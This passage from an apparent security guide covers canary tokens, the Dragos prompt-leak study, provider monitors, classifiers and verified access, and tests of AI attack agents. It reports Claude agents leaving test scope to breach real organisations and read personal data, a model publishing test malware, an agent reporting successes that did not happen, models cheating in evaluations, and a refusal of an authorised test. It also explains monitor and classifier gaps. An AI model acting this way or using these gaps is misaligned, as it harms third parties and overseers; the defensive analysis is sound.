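A canary token is a decoy credential, link or record that raises an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The false-alarm rate can be very low because nobody needs the decoy for legitimate work. Suppose the example firm's decoys caught only 30% of bad sessions but caused one false alarm a month. Then 90% of alarms would be real if the firm had one bad session a day, and about 8% would be real if it had one every hundred days. That 8% is roughly ten times the figure for the two independent signals.

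Decoy servers run by hrbrmstr show how quickly such an alarm can come. The servers offered files that seemed to contain AWS credentials. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds the thief was trying to use them to run an Amazon model on Bedrock. AWS refused all 19 calls because the decoy credentials belonged to a role whose only policy denied everything. Over six days, thieves took more than 50 sets and got nothing from them.

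In one theft on 3 September, the thief's machine never appeared in the decoy servers' logs. AWS raised the alarm when the thief tried the stolen canary credential. A canary can therefore reveal a theft that the compromised machine's logs did not record.

The action that should trigger the alarm depends on the decoy. A backup program may copy a file containing a decoy key every night, so a login with the key should trigger the alarm, but opening the file should not. Reading a decoy customer record is suspicious in itself, because a support worker has no case for a customer who doesn't exist. If the assistant opens the record, either someone is collecting customer records or the case limit has failed. Approved bulk exports should leave out the decoys, or each export will set off an alarm.

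Decoy customer records are good at catching bulk copying but often miss a small theft. Suppose the firm adds 50 invented customers to its 500,000 real ones. A thief who copied 1,000 records at random would have about a 10% chance of copying at least one invented customer. The chance rises to about 64% at 10,000 records and over 99% at 49,000, the number a thief could take in seven weeks under the firm's total cap.

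Careful placement of decoys can help detect a small theft. If the firm makes all 50 decoys look like wealthy customers, they join the 5,000 real customers a fraudster would most want. A thief who picked 200 records at random from the whole database would have a 2% chance of hitting a decoy. Sorting customers by spending first and taking 200 from the wealthy group would raise that chance to about 87%. But a departing salesman who copied only customers he knew would avoid every decoy.

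Each decoy can also have its own email address. If a message arrives at an address that exists only in that record, the record has left the firm, even if nobody noticed the theft. Using different addresses in different systems would show which copy leaked.

### The Dragos experiment

Dragos, the industrial security firm that examined files from the Mexican breaches, used decoys to find leaks at companies whose logs it couldn't see. Between July and November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts.

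Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) explains that the decoys existed only in prompts. If someone used a decoy, that person or someone upstream must have read the prompt that contained it, and Dragos could look up which service had received that prompt and when.

The team found attackers inside three companies that run models for others. One breach dated back to mid-July, and none of the companies knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them. The companies had been processing real customers' requests alongside the decoys, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

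In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users. Dragos eventually saw the decoy keys in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Resellers on an AI marketplace and a Chinese AI laboratory also used the decoys. In many cases the prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag, which asks the provider not to keep them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), Dragos's own account, reports that the flag was ignored. HD Moore, the firm's chief research officer, also pointed out that the flag does not help when an attacker is already inside the provider.

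OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded on 22 November. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections to models. Dragos had flagged some of these connections, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Its removal of the providers strongly suggests that it believed the findings, although Dragos sells security products and benefits from the attention.

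There were at least three breaches, but Dragos could not have detected a thief who copied the prompts and never tried the keys or opened the links. The experiment also doesn't show what share of all AI providers have intruders, because Dragos chose which services to test.

The method is useful to the example firm because its own logs don't show what happens to a prompt after it is sent to the provider. The firm could have a test account send a few prompts a day, each with its own decoy key, to every AI service it uses. An alarm from one of these keys would be a strong reason to stop sending real prompts to the service that received that key, though it would not prove that anyone had stolen real prompts.

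### Whether AI agents take the bait

Neither of these cases measures how readily an AI agent uses a decoy. The thief on hrbrmstr's servers ran a script that worked through a fixed list of file names. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the attackers had already been trying the keys for days when they added ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, on 1 November. A proper experiment would give AI agents and human testers the same decoys and the same goal, then compare how many decoys each group used and how soon.

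There is reason to expect agents to use decoy credentials. In the campaigns against Perplexity and others, a single Cairn agent created 276 further tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends but later returned to 19 of them for new ideas. An agent that works this way will probably test a credential soon after finding it, because testing takes almost no effort. It may also retry a decoy that failed earlier, which would set off the alarm again.

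A capable model may also recognise a decoy, particularly one that looks too convenient. The firm can make this harder by giving decoys names, dates and formats like those of its real files. It can also keep the list of decoys where the assistant cannot read it, because an intruder could otherwise ask the assistant which credentials are fake.

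## What the AI provider can see and stop

The example firm cannot tell from its logs what an outside attacker told an AI agent to do, but the provider of the agent's model may have a record of those instructions. The provider may also notice the attack before the victim does. Anthropic found GTG-1002's campaign in its records of how customers used Claude. How much a provider can find depends on what its customers send it, how long it keeps that material, and whether the attacker uses its service.

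### What passes through the provider's service

The provider of a hosted model receives the operator's instructions, the agent's tool calls and any results returned to the model. If a scan finds 400 servers and the agent reads the list, the provider receives the list too. The provider also has the account's payment details and network addresses, and the time and size of every request. In the GTG-1002 case, far more data went into Claude than came out as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

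The provider cannot see inside the victim's network, so it can learn that a stolen login worked only from the agent's reports, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The provider also cannot see programs the attacker runs outside the agent, requests to another company's model, or a model the attacker runs privately.

A provider can also watch the firm's own assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for Astra, a model released in September 2026. The monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. It can pause the conversation and alert the customer's security team. This might catch an assistant redirected by planted text. However, the monitor runs alongside the agent, so data can leave before the monitor intervenes.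 For some requests that programs send directly to OpenAI, it cannot connect the agent's steps or pause its work, so the example firm should check whether its assistant sends such requests.

### Refusals and classifiers

Providers first train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get past refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the set from attacks on its older models and tested Astra without its other safeguards, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

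A classifier checks requests or responses separately from the model, so getting the model to comply is not enough. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the response. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this classifier detects a likely problem, the system holds back the rest of the answer until a second check is complete.

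The provider must decide how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block because they resemble harmful ones. A wider margin catches more attacks but interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic widened the margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When Fable's safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead.

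| What the provider tested | Conditions | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's refusals alone | Cyber requests written to defeat refusals | 8.5% not refused |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Offensive tasks with no attempt at evasion | All blocked |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Automated attacks lasting 400 turns | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5's safeguards | All users' sessions | Triggered in under 5% |

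According to SC Media, Anthropic said most tasks in the automated test were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful attack on more complex, realistic ones. Results also depend on who does the testing. Four outside organisations found no way past Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found some ways past them that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added further protections.

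The Hacker News (2026) points out that the last figure in the table includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also a share of all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with security. If 3% of sessions involved legitimate security work, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and still trigger in under 5% of sessions overall. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in initial tests, Fable 5's safeguards rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, but it says the classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

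It is harder to show that the safeguards deter real attackers. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable, or of Mythos, its less restricted version, in the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable had been public for less than three months of that time, and attackers were getting what they needed from older models.

### Judging a whole campaign

Many steps in a theft are also ordinary jobs. Administrators list services, test logins and summarise databases every day, so a classifier that sees one such request has little reason to block it. The evidence builds up over many requests:

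odds of an attacker after n requests = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here, each r is how many times as common a request is among attackers as among honest customers. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an account makes ten different requests, each three times as common among attackers. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 3 in 100,000. If the requests are independent, the chance after all ten is about 37%, because 3¹⁰ is roughly 59,000. A system that judged each request separately and then discarded it would never estimate a chance above about 3 in 100,000.

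The requests are not independent, because an authorised tester might make all ten. The sequence may therefore show that someone is testing a network's security without showing whether they have permission. Other facts about the account, such as its targets, can help. Few testers would have permission to attack the mixture of companies and government agencies in several countries that GTG-1002 targeted. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

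A provider can also compare accounts that share payment details, network addresses or working methods. When a company serves many people through one account, OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each person's requests. OpenAI can then restrict one person for misuse without cutting off everyone else.

### Bans and warnings to victims

OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account by monitoring it more closely, making the model refuse more requests, restricting its cyber capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. Anthropic's investigation into GTG-1002 took ten days, which would be too slow to stop the fastest thefts, such as the ShinyHunters affiliate's 34-hour theft of login tokens.

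Stolen credentials can still work after the provider bans the attacker's account, but a warning may lead the victim to cancel them. The provider may know which organisation the agent attacked and which login it used, because both can appear in the tool calls. Anthropic says it warned organisations affected by GTG-1002 "as appropriate", so it is unclear how many it warned and how soon. The example firm can make itself easier to warn by publishing a security contact address that someone checks every day.

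Sharing evidence with other providers matters when an attacker uses more than one model, as in the Mexican breaches. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners and authorities where appropriate. Network addresses are useful for searching old logs, but less useful for blocking once the attacker changes them.

### Promises not to keep data

A provider can compare requests over several weeks only if it stores them, which many companies' zero-retention agreements prohibit. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an exception. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of most customers who previously had zero retention. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records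 each time they do.

Keeping prompts for 30 days would cover only part of an operation as long as the seven-week one in Mexico, although Anthropic can keep flagged material for longer. Even 30 days of retention may conflict with a bank's or law firm's duties to its clients. Retained prompts are also another copy of sensitive data that a thief could steal.

Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns without giving their staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that outsiders could not yet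 check the privacy claim because OpenAI had not published the technical details. By late November, OpenAI required the system for customers who wanted zero retention with its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account. Automated systems search the logs for misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then send alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to assign staff to review the alerts. This suits cases where a thief has taken the customer's key, because the customer knows what its own staff are working on. But if the customer were the attacker, the alert would only warn the attacker, so Anthropic has to be careful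 about which organisations it admits. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available in October 2026.

### Verified access for security professionals

A classifier cannot determine from a request whether the network's owner has agreed to a test, and GTG-1002's operators had claimed to work for security companies. Providers therefore check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its scheme. By the autumn, both companies had tiers of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's help pages for its scheme, Daybreak.

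| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Identity check; organisations need multi-factor login and must replace keys at least every seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations with professional testers, up to 75 users | Authorised intrusion tests and exploit development | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
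| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and a list of permitted network addresses |

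In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic also blocks mass data exfiltration without exception. An earlier October version of Anthropic's rules says the company also considers whether someone could pass the capabilities on or compel an organisation to give access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

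OpenAI measured how much its default safeguards limit defensive work. With them on, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved proving a flaw could be exploited and 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, which simulate attacks to test defences. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92% and 76.9%. These figures show how much verified users could benefit, but not how many attackers the checks keep out. In late November, most Blue users could not get that benefit because OpenAI still applied standard safeguards to Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI told them to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead.

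Verification can fail too. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check. But OpenAI later found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

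Defenders without verification can be blocked when they most need help. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain malware that searched for Claude Code's own files, and getting a policy refusal. Safeguards also blocked investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were examining an intrusion. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in October. The example firm should therefore apply before an incident. It should also test its approved account on typical work, since approval doesn't remove every block.

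### Stolen AI keys

An AI key is a credential that a program sends with each request so the provider knows whose account to charge. A thief can sell the key or use it at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.

GTG-50029, the activist who attacked European political groups for a month, used stolen keys to get free computing power and hide their activity. The activist searched publicly available software containers for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and spread requests among them. This mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Banning the accounts would have cut off the owners as well.

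In the GTG-50014 intrusions, thieves took victims' AI keys from the companies that supplied the victims' business software, so an organisation could lose a key without anyone breaking into its own systems. The thieves used one of these keys for attacks over three weeks, and in that time they also used it to keep working on an online shop for stolen payment cards. One member of the group also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that programmers had left inside.

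Stolen keys also supply resellers that offer cheap access to AI models. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. A company that bought such a service would expose its prompts and keys to the reseller.

The owner can limit the damage in several ways:

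- **Spending limits.** Suppose the example firm's assistant costs £200 a day and its key has a limit of £250. A thief could spend £50 a day without reaching the limit, or £1,050 over three weeks. A thief who spent more would stop the assistant, which staff would notice. The firm should give each application its own key and limit, so that one theft does not stop everything.
- **Restricted origins.** OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed. If the provider offers the same restriction for ordinary keys, a thief cannot use a copied key from another network. This does not work for a key inside a phone app, because the app's users connect from everywhere. The firm should keep that key on its own server and have the app send requests there.
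- **Rotation.** If the firm replaces a key every seven days, a thief who takes it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, instead of three weeks. That is still long enough for many intrusions. Replacement also achieves little if malware on the same machine steals the new key.

Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted system and receives a short-lived token. This means programmers have no permanent key that they could accidentally leave in public code.

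Even with these measures, the provider can't tell whether a request within the limits came from the owner. The firm can compare the provider's usage records with its own gateway's log, as it does with its databases' logs, to find requests that someone else may have sent. It should also ask its software suppliers which of the firm's AI keys they hold.

### Models that no provider watches

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If an attacker runs the model on private computers, no provider receives the prompts, and there is no account to ban. Even if the model's maker trained it to refuse harmful requests, the attacker can weaken those refusals with further training. Free software can handle much of the rest of the attack. Anthropic found GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 using publicly available frameworks for running offensive agents, such as PentAGI.

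This weakens the case for strict safeguards on hosted models. If a downloaded model can do the same job, the safeguards mainly burden honest testers, while attackers switch to models that are harder to monitor. The case is stronger if hosted models are much better at the work or easier to run at scale, and attackers' behaviour gives some evidence that they are. GTG-50020 kept trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and others went to considerable trouble to steal keys for hosted models when they could have downloaded a model for free.

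But these examples come from Anthropic, which sees only attackers who use Claude or try to. Attackers who used a downloaded model and never tried Claude would not appear in its records, so the examples cannot show how many of them there are. Their victims might still detect them, because the scans, logins and queries would reach the victims' systems whichever model the attackers used.

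## Testing the defences

The only evidence of an attack may be on the victim's own systems, so the example firm needs to know whether its limits and alarms work. It can test them with authorised attacks on its own systems. In a mapping test, an AI agent starts with an ordinary employee's login, tries to list the firm's 400 servers, and looks for invented records that the firm has marked. In a disclosure test, people try to make the firm's assistant reveal invented customers and false passwords.

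### Permission, scope and stopping rules

Someone with authority over each system has to agree to the test in writing. The firm can't give permission for a supplier's service, so the supplier has to agree as well. The written agreement should list the systems, accounts, dates and permitted actions, and name the people who can stop the test.

An agent may exceed those limits even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three real organisations during tests meant to be simulated. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the prompts described the environment as simulated and without internet access, but did not limit where the models could look. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner,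 Irregular, knew about.

In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. GovTech reports that over four runs the model obtained credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It continued after identifying the system as real.

The firm should enforce the test's scope with a firewall, and test the firewall before each run. Any invented company in the test should use a name and domain that the firm owns.

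The test also needs a way to end early. SecurityWeek describes another Anthropic test in which the model could neither reach its target nor abandon the task. The model got into a third party's system, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the computing budget ran out.

Agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also left their permitted scope in July 2026. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It discovered the problem when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. A firm that tests with safeguards off needs at least this level of monitoring.

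In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a live university network. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers warn that a large scan alone can slow critical services. The example firm could stop its own test if a service slows, if the agent contacts an unlisted system or opens a real person's record, or if staff find signs of a genuine intruder.

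The safest data for the test is a copy of the customer database with invented customers. But a copy may not reproduce mistakes in the live system, such as a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. The firm could test on the copy first, then place a few marked records in the live system and test there, with tighter limits on what the agent may open.

### Incalmo's simulated networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They modelled one network on the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. The agent had to steal data in 10 of the networks and gain full control of key machines in the other 30.

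Incalmo uses a language model mainly to plan. The model chooses a broad task, such as scanning a network or copying data out, and conventional programs carry it out and record what they find. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier system, in which the same model wrote its own low-level commands, succeeded in only three. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees.

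Incalmo counted as successful in a network if it reached at least one target in at least one of five attempts. It reached at least one target in all five attempts in 28 networks, but collected every target in only nine, even with all five attempts combined. The three networks where it failed required scans from both inside and outside the network, and the planner did not seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results.

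The software around the model mattered more than the model's size. In a smaller set of ten networks, Incalmo succeeded in nine with small models. When the researchers replaced its broad tasks with low-level ones, it succeeded in none of them with any of the ten models tested. The study did not include human testers, so it cannot show whether a professional would have done better.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

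Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with people by giving ten security professionals and several AI systems access to part of a large research university's network, with about 8,000 machines. All started with a student's permissions. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten.

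ARTEMIS has a supervising agent that assigns work to other agents and a separate component that checks their findings. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 vulnerabilities, of which nine were valid. Severe and technically difficult findings scored higher. By number of valid findings alone, this version would have come third, because two of the professionals had 13 each.

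The other version used only GPT-5. Just 55% of its submissions were valid, but it beat half of the professionals. Both versions had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface.

Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester, but the $18 does not include the cost of the two people watching the agents.

The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but nobody found more than 13. The example firm should therefore expect one tester, human or AI, to miss most of what a larger group would find.

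Incalmo, which had done very well on simulated networks, found nothing at the university. It stalled during its early exploration because its fixed set of tasks did not suit the environment. Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 rather than Claude Sonnet 4, but the result still suggests that success on a simulated network may not carry over to a real one.

Claude Code also found nothing, because it refused the task. A refusal is not evidence of how secure the network is, so the firm should treat the test as not run. The firm may need its AI provider's approval for security work before it can run the test.

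### The UK institute's corporate networks

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full control. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's post.

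A newer version of the same model soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the newer version's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

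AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt would cost up to $500. With six successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost up to about $830. A professional who took 20 hours at $60 an hour would cost $1,200.

| Study | Network | Human comparison | Best result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | 40 simulated networks, 22–50 machines each | None | At least one target in 37 networks | Up to $15 per attack |
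| Lin and colleagues | Live university network, about 8,000 machines | Ten professionals | Second place, nine valid vulnerabilities | $18 an hour for some versions |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Simulated corporate network, 32 steps | Estimated 20 hours for an expert | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Second simulated network | None reported | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |

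The first two studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. AISI's scores from May 2026 appear to be the newest for its networks, but they predate both GPT-6 and the Claude 5 models. OpenAI's red-teaming results for GPT-6 Astra come from different tasks, so they are not comparable with these scores. There is evidence on Claude 5 from another of the July incidents, an accident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malware it had made for a test to a public download site, and 15 systems downloaded it. This shows that the model could affect real systems, but not how often it would complete a planned attack.

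The newer models are probably more capable. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, so a firm that tested only once a year would end up relying on results from much weaker agents.

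Attackers who download open-weight models may not be far behind those who use the best models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best by six to ten months, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. But the later tests covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the best models' more recent jumps.

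### Missing defenders and alarms

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. The tests also didn't penalise models for setting off alerts, so an agent as conspicuous as the one that attacked Perplexity would lose no marks for being noticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute therefore "cannot say for sure" how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended systems.

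Singer and colleagues also tested without defenders. At the university, IT staff knew about the test and approved actions their systems flagged, so the study did not measure whether they would have stopped a real intruder. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for testing security, concludes that simulated networks of several machines are still too small, simple and static to support general conclusions about large companies.

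Some newer tests include alerting systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models as agents to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. This was one product in one environment, but it suggests that a firm should not assume a standard alerting product will notice an agent. AISI also plans to add active defences to its simulated networks.

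In October 2026, Cathedral, an American security start-up, tested Anthropic, a company with working alarms, and said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test its systems. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral had permission to test, but the two companies disagree about whether it kept to the terms.

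The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic says they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours do not cover the whole effort.

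Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, but the agents had already read sensitive data. "The same day" could mean anything from minutes to most of a day, so it is too vague to help another firm set a response-time target.

### Testing the assistant with decoys

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo test models in simulated offices. The disclosure test uses the example firm's own assistant, with its actual permissions and connections.

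The firm places decoys in every source the assistant can search, including the customer database, the support mailbox and the file store. Each decoy is a unique canary token, so the firm can trace a leak to its source. False passwords should open only empty accounts.

The testers then take different roles. One can only send the firm email, as any stranger could. Another has a warehouse worker's login, which opens no customer records, and a third has a support worker's login with a few assigned cases. The firm has to define a leak separately for each role. The assistant is working correctly if it shows the support worker an invented customer on an assigned case, but showing the same customer to the warehouse worker is a leak.

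Any data sent out during a test should go to a server the firm controls. Software can search the assistant's answers, tool calls and outgoing traffic for the decoys. It may miss a decoy that the assistant has summarised or translated, so someone should also read a sample of the sessions.

For each attempt, the firm should record which control stopped it. If the model ignores all 100 planted emails, no attempt reaches the database's case limit or the list of allowed sites, so those controls remain untested. The testers can check them by calling the tools directly with the assistant's credential, as if the model had been completely misdirected. If they can open an unassigned customer's record this way, the firm has been relying on the model to refuse such requests.

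The firm should also give the assistant ordinary work during the test, including awkward but legitimate requests, because an assistant that blocked everything would leak no decoys but would be useless.

### What to record

The table gives invented results for both tests. The first five rows come from the mapping test, in which the firm placed 20 decoys. The disclosure test should record decoys, outgoing data and alarm times in the same way.

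| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems found | Real servers on the agent's list, divided by all servers | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Decoys reached | Decoys the agent opened, divided by all decoys | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Data that got out | Decoys that arrived at the firm's collecting server | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Time to first alarm | From the agent's first action to the first alert | 38 minutes |
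| Time to cut-off | From the agent's first action to the loss of all its access | 95 minutes |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked | Legitimate tasks refused, divided by all legitimate tasks | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |

In this example, the first alarm came after 38 minutes, but staff took another 57 minutes to cut the agent off, for a total of 95. If the two decoys left the network after an hour, a faster response would have stopped them from leaving, while an extra alarm at minute 38 would have made no difference. Incalmo's successful attacks all took less than 95 minutes, though on much smaller networks.

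The controls also wrongly blocked 1.4% of tasks. If they blocked the same share of the firm's 10,000 daily sessions, staff would lose 140 sessions a day and might start looking for ways around the controls.

To measure the response fairly, the firm should not tell the staff who handle alarms when the test will happen. A manager who does know should be available throughout, so that nobody reports the test to the police or ignores a real intruder because they think the intrusion is part of the test.

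Testers should take the results from system logs and the decoys' alarms, not from the agent's own report. The Decoder reports that when AISI checked five leading models for cheating in security tests, all five used shortcuts or forbidden actions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An agent might, for example, find a decoy's contents in the testers' notes and report that it had broken into the database. Someone therefore has to read the record of each apparent success.

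### What a test with no leaks can show

Suppose the assistant leaks nothing in 100 attempts. The true leak rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not appear in 100 tries. If each attempt independently has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

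With no leaks in 100 attempts, the bound is 2.95%, and with none in 300 it is 0.99%. Testers call the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, the "rule of three". One leak in 100 attempts raises the bound to about 4.7%.

These bounds assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers write ten different emails and send each one ten times. If the assistant always responds to the same email in the same way, only ten of the attempts are independent, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 3%. Similarly, if repeated attempts at a scenario always had the same outcome, the 72 scenarios in Anthropic's commissioned test of Claude Code would give a bound of about 4%.

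The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. If all 300 attempts used planted emails, the result does not cover shared documents or stolen logins. An attacker can look for a method the testers did not think of. The firm should hold back some test attacks while it repairs its defences, since defences that stop the attacks it has studied may not stop new ones. It should also repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the firm connects a new tool.

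Even a low leak rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. The firm would need about 5,700 independent test attacks without a leak to show with 95% confidence that an attacker who sent 200 planted emails had less than a 10% chance of causing one. Few firms could write that many different attacks. It is far easier to check that the database refuses every record outside the assigned cases, because ordinary software applies that rule the same way however the attacker words the email.

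## Containing an intrusion and reconstructing it

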